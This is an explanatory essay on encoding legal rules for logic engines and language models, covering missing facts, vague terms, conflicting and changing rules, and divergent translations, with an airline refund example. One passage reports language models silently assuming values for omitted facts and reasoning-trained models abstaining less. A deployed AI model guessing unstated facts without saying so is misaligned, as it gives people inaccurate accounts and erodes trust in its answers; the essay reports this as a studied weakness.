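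Results are much less predictable when the model has to write the rules itself. The engine improved o3's tax answers, but it turned many of GPT-5's right answers into abstentions. Checking whether a program runs is also a poor way to decide when to abstain, because it catches faulty code but misses a wrong filing status. Agreement between two answers worked better for GPT-5. The certificates from FOL-Proof check the translation, but they greatly reduce coverage.

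An engine can also lower accuracy where the answer depends on what a text leaves unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, models decided whether a statement followed from a clause in a confidentiality agreement, contradicted it, or did neither. They translated the clause and the statement into logic, and then either a solver or the model itself drew the conclusion from the formulas. For all five models, the solver was less accurate than the model reading the formulas. For four of them, it was also less accurate than the model judging the English text directly. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 63% on the English text, 75% with the solver and 83% when it read the formulas itself.

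The solver made different mistakes, though. With DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy fell from 68% to 45%, partly because many outputs were unusable. Wrong "follows" answers, given when the clause did not settle the question, fell from 12% to 1% of cases, while missed valid conclusions rose from 10% to 22%. A company that mainly fears relying on a right its contract does not give it might still prefer the solver, if someone reviews the cases it leaves undecided.

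## Missing facts, vague terms and conflicting rules

Suppose every sentence of the refund policy has a faithful translation, but nobody recorded when Ana's new flight arrived. Under negation as failure, the engine then answers that the airline owes her nothing. That answer is wrong, even though every step of the derivation is valid.

### Gaps in the record

The engine's "no" depends on the closed-world assumption. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) points out that standard databases also make this assumption. Whether it is right depends partly on who has to prove what. *Not What You Meant* (2026) compares negation as failure to the presumption of innocence, under which a failure to prove guilt leads to acquittal. If the airline required passengers to prove their delays, "no refund" would be correct until Ana produced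 evidence. The policy doesn't specify who must prove a delay, so a programmer who uses negation as failure decides for the airline, perhaps without noticing.

Missing facts can cause many of the errors that remain after careful translation. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program by hand to decide whether Korean listed companies counted as small or medium-sized. The program agreed with the companies' own annual reports in 89.1% of 10,901 cases. Of the 60 disagreements Bae examined, about 32% pointed to ownership rules that the program left out, and 27% to a grace period that the company had used before the data began. These shares are rough because Bae had no ownership data to confirm them, but one public list supports the explanation. Of the 333 cases where the company belonged to a large business group, the program classified 136 as small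 or medium-sized, but the companies reported that status in only 12.

One remedy is to make the program prove a denial as well as a grant (`=<` means "at most"):

```
refund(X)    if rebooked(X) and hours_late(X, H) and H > 3.
no_refund(X) if rebooked(X) and hours_late(X, H) and H =< 3.
```

Without an arrival time, the engine can prove neither conclusion and reports "unknown". *NeSy-RAG* instructs its model to write every rule in both positive and negative form, such as `is_required` and `is_not_required`. This roughly doubles the number of rules, and the two versions will conflict if someone changes the limit in only one of them. Negative facts, such as that Ben did not accept a rebooking, must also be recorded.

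Each "unknown" takes staff time to resolve, but the engine can first test whether the missing fact matters. It runs the query once with a short delay and once with a long one. Ana's answer changes, so someone has to find out when she arrived. Ben's answer stays the same because the lateness rule applies only to rebooked passengers.

The airline can also declare which of its records are complete. If its system captures every rebooking made at its own desks, a missing entry means "no" for passengers who use those desks, but "unknown" for those who booked through a travel agent. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of language models, applies the same principle strictly, so records that are complete for a different person, period or kind of information do not count. For example, a complete list of June's rebookings is not evidence about July's. Someone has to keep these declarations accurate,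 because a false one would again lead the system to answer "no" when the answer is unknown.

Asking Ana may be the easiest remedy, but a yes-or-no question of the kind *NeSy-RAG* uses, such as "Did you arrive more than three hours late?", makes her apply the rule herself. Asking "When did you arrive?" leaves that to the engine. Ana also has money at stake, so the airline will want to check her reply against its flight records.

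A better language model could notice the gap, ask about it or look up the flight elsewhere. It could not know an arrival time that nobody recorded, and models have tended to guess. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which concerns people who represent themselves in court, cites tests in which models assumed values for omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time. It also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found in 2025 that larger models were hardly better at abstaining and that training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average. Newer models may guess less often. Either way, ordinary software can block a decision on Ana's claim while the arrival time is blank.

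### Knowledge that no text supplies

Even a complete record may not settle Ana's case. Suppose the airline moved her to an afternoon flight, cancelled that one too, and flew her out in the evening. The policy refers to a passenger's "rebooked flight", which could mean either flight. Someone has to add a rule that defines the term, for example as the last flight the passenger boarded. Someone also has to decide whether a flight arrives when it lands or when its doors open.

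Even very simple laws have such gaps. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits, using a car's recorded speed over an hour-long commute. The sensor took readings continuously, so the programmers had to decide whether a long run of readings above the limit was one offence or many. According to Practical Ethics, the law's drafters did not have automated enforcement in mind.

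Programmers may fill these gaps with whatever they find online. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, observed 15 small teams turning an extract from US bankruptcy law into an advice program. One programmer searched for "dependents" and found the tax law definition, without realising that bankruptcy law defines the term differently. Several teams read the law as letting people escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan, and they built this reading into their programs, although one programmer remarked that it "doesn't seem right".

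A language model could help a great deal here by listing the questions that the refund policy leaves open. Delgrande and colleagues, reporting on a 2022 workshop, still listed common-sense reasoning as a major challenge for logic-based systems, which struggle even with "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly". Current language models handle such sentences easily. But their suggestions are only plausible guesses about what the airline means, so someone at the airline has to approve them. Approval is easier if the program keeps each assumption as a separate, labelled rule, because a tester can then change one assumption and see which answers change.

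Past decisions provide another check. Korean law gives a company that outgrows the limits three more years of small-business status, counted "from the year following the year in which the cause arose". Bae could read this phrase as giving either of two starting years. The choice affected 370 cases in the main comparison, and the companies' reports matched the earlier start in 280 of them. To guard against fitting the rule to the data, Bae also chose the starting year using half of the companies and tested it on the other half. The earlier start again did better, with 89.2% agreement compared with 86.8%. This is good evidence of how companies apply the law, though they could all be applying it wrongly.

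### Vague terms

Suppose the airline also promises to pay for "reasonable" meals while passengers wait, and Ana claims $45 for dinner. The record is complete and `reasonable(45)` translates the condition faithfully, but nothing in the program determines whether it is true. Lawyers call this problem open texture, meaning that a general term has clear cases but no fixed boundary.

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) illustrates vague terms with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park. A car falls within what Hart called the "core of settled meaning", but a bicycle, a toy car or a tank on a war memorial falls within the "penumbra of doubt", where a judge has to use discretion. Legislators often choose vague words deliberately. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), terms such as "fair" and "unconscionable" give courts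 discretion to decide case by case when a strict rule would be unjust or no rule exists.

Court decisions can settle some doubtful cases. Heydari and Leowald describe a theory by John Horty in which each decision ranks the reasons on either side. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. Later courts must then ban a motor scooter, which presents the same danger, but allow a child's tricycle, because the reason for the ban doesn't apply to it. They can decide either way about an ambulance, because the earlier court never weighed emergency use. An engine could apply such a ranking, but someone would first have to use judgement to identify the reasons in each decision.

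Many legal decisions require weighing several factors at once. The immigration questions in *DeonticBench* come from a US office that hears appeals against immigration decisions. The researchers collected 6,483 rulings from 2022 to 2025 and selected 242, half of them successful appeals. They limited the period because newer rulings can change how officials interpret the law. The officials' assessment would have revealed the result, so GPT-5-mini wrote a facts-only account of each case and people revised it. The facts can never be completely separated from the assessment, because an official who weighs factors also chooses which facts to mention.

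The answer key simplifies these rulings further. It counts an appeal as successful if the office approved the application or sent it back for another look. Applications were typically sent back because evidence was missing or the first office had made a procedural error. A program could therefore be marked wrong for correctly finding that an applicant had not met the criteria.

With Ana's dinner, the simplest solution is for the engine to stop and ask a person whether $45 is reasonable, but it matters who that person is. The bankruptcy law in Escher and colleagues' study cancels a student loan only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", and US courts use two competing tests for this. Six of the nine teams without a lawyer left the phrase unresolved, typically by repeating it in a question to the debtor, who has an interest in saying yes and probably doesn't know either test. Some rule-based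 tools show users extracts from past cases to help them decide, and *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (2023) has a model explain what such cases established. An independent official would be a better choice than the debtor, but would need time for every case.

The airline could instead define "reasonable" as at most $40 a meal. This definition takes little work to apply, gives consistent results and is easy to audit. The airline is entitled to define terms in its own policy, but a bank can't do the same for a statute. In Escher and colleagues' study, five of the six teams that included a law student turned the courts' tests into narrow questions, and the programs made the law look stricter than it is. A fixed definition can also become outdated. Bae describes German rules under which insurers can challenge a hospital's right to perform a procedure if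 they have "justified substantial doubts" that it will treat enough patients. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that kept this right rose from 34% to 64%. A definition based on the early decisions would have been far too strict for the later ones.

A language model can also make the judgement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that some US judges have tried this. Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained", and Joshua Deahl asked a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. Supporters say models capture how most readers understand a word and make rulings cheaper and more consistent, while critics doubt that the models are reliable.

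Heydari and Leowald propose marking every such judgement. The engine would prove every step in Ana's derivation except "a $45 dinner is reasonable", which would carry a label showing that it came from a model. Ana would know which step to contest. Their system would guarantee that the argument covers every required step, but not that the judgement is right. A marked judgement with a right of appeal to a person seems sensible for a dinner, but an immigration case should go to a person from the start.

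Better models would not remove this obstacle, although they may predict court decisions more accurately than most lawyers. When legislators write "fair" into a statute, they leave the decision to a court, and a model's prediction has no legal authority.

### Rules that conflict

Clear rules can contradict each other, especially when they come from different sources. Lawyers generally settle conflicts by three principles: a higher authority prevails over a lower one, a specific rule over a general one, and a later rule over an earlier one. An engine can apply the first and third if each rule is labeled with its source and date. Specificity is harder to compute. A rule about island flights is more specific than a rule about all flights, but neither it nor a rule about flights in bad weather is more specific than the other.

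The principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one can conflict with the principle that a later rule prevails over an earlier one. Suppose the airline's 2022 rules grant refunds on island flights after two hours, and its 2025 rules deny all refunds for delays of three hours or less. Fay arrives on an island two and a half hours late. She gets a refund if the more specific 2022 rule prevails, but not if the later 2025 rule does. The right answer may depend on whether the airline meant to abolish the island exception in 2025, which someone has to find out.

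A solver can check the rules for contradictions before anyone relies on them, as it does in Callewaert and colleagues' system. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes the same check for a translated financial law. But sentences 1 and 2 of the refund policy would pass this check even as strict rules, because they contradict each other only in a case like Carl's. Revising the rules until they pass could also hide a real conflict in the law that a lawyer would want to know about.

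Reporting the conflict is safer. Heydari and Leowald base their design on Catala, a programming language for statutes. In Catala, each general rule has a list of exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies, it returns the general rule's result, or reports a gap if the general rule's condition isn't met. If both rules were entered as exceptions, the program would report a conflict for Fay's claim, and a person would decide the claim. Catala has helped find an error in the official software for French family benefits.

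The engine should not have to wait for that decision to answer questions that don't depend on the disputed point. ErgoAI's "undefined" and the four-valued logic used by Allen and colleagues both allow this.

Better models should find more conflicts, since they can compare thousands of pages from different sources. They could also suggest which principle applies. But if the sources really contradict each other, only someone with authority over them can resolve the conflict.

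### Rules that change

Suppose the airline lowers the limit for rebooked passengers from three hours to two on 1 June. It cancelled Dana's flight on 31 May, and she arrived on 1 June, exactly three hours late. She gets a refund if the rule in force on the arrival date applies, but not if the rule in force on the cancellation date does. The amendment should specify which date counts, and the program has to keep both versions because passengers will still be filing claims about May.

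Provisions of this kind can be easy to miss. In 2015 Korea replaced its test for small and medium-sized companies. An article at the end of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018, but the main text of the law does not mention this. Bae's program at first matched 83% to 86% of companies' reports for 2015 to 2017. Adding the article and a rule that companies can use the grace period only once raised this to 89% to 90%. By comparison, applying the 2025 revenue limits to all earlier years changed only 3.5% of the decisions about company size.

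The same article leaves open whether a company that was still too large when the special status ended in 2018 was entitled to the ordinary three-year grace period. The answer affects 189 cases. The companies' reports fit "no grace period" in 130 of them and the opposite reading in 59. Bae found no official ruling, and the split had been close before an audit corrected some of the data, so the evidence favours "no grace period" but doesn't settle the question.

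Models and search tools often choose the wrong version of a law. Bae cites Huang and colleagues, who tested nine language models on 51,956 Chinese court judgments from around the time a new civil code took effect and found a strong bias towards the newer law. Bae also cites Cymbler, who found that a standard search method never retrieved the correct version of French tax provisions. Software that stores every version with its dates could fix much of this. Transitional articles will remain harder, because lawyers can disagree about when they stop applying.

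After an amendment, the programmer should rerun all the old test cases and confirm that only the intended answers have changed. A solver can also search for every kind of case in which the old and new programs differ. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) suggests this use for its method of comparing different translations of one law. For the airline, the programs should differ only for rebooked passengers who arrived more than two and at most three hours late. Any other difference means the programmer changed something by accident.

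### Different programs from the same law

Teams that translate the same law independently often produce programs that give different answers. The legal extract in Escher and colleagues' study covered debts from fraud, child support and similar obligations, and student loans. A correct program assesses each debt separately, but only two of the 15 programs did so. One came from the nine teams of programmers and the other from the six teams that paired a programmer with a law student. Some programs stopped asking questions once the user reported one kind of debt, so a parent who owed child support would never learn about relief for a student loan. The teams did not recognise their errors.

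Several law students understood the law but gave their partners outlines that did not cover people with more than one kind of debt. In the successful mixed team, the two partners kept explaining the law and the code to each other, and the law student eventually wrote the design as "if … else" instructions. The participants were mostly students with at most five hours for the task, so an experienced company would probably do better. The study still suggests that adding a lawyer is not enough if the lawyer never checks the finished program.

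Experienced coders also translate the same law differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three coders separately translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act. They shared at most 10% of their terms and had no identical rules, and only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. Before translating the next set of provisions, they agreed on a list of terms. They then shared about 58% of their terms but only 1% of their rules. The share of rules in common rose to 39% after the researchers standardised names and layout. Much of the disagreement was therefore stylistic, since one coder may write a single rule where another writes two. The rest is hard to judge because only a court can interpret a provision authoritatively, and it does so only when someone disputes that provision in court.

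Vernie and Grabmair had nine leading models translate ten provisions of EU law, then compared the decisions each translation produces so that differences of style would not count. A language model matched the concepts in each pair of translations, and 304 pairs had enough in common to compare. A solver found that about half of these pairs disagreed on at least one case. The researchers gave the models only the article in question, without the guidance or related provisions that a lawyer would consult, so this result probably overstates how much the models would disagree in practice.

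Some disagreements came from plain mistakes. EU consumer law puts the burden on the seller to prove that a contract term was individually negotiated. Kimi K2.5 turned this rule of proof into an extra condition that the customer had to meet. The comparison exposed the mistake because other models had read the rule correctly. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both treated one example of a non-negotiated term as the full definition, and the comparison could not expose this shared error.

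Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but they may still disagree on some points. The EU's AI Act restricts systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. A system of this kind sold to police forces was banned under four models' translations of the law and allowed under four others. The European Commission and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also read the exception differently.
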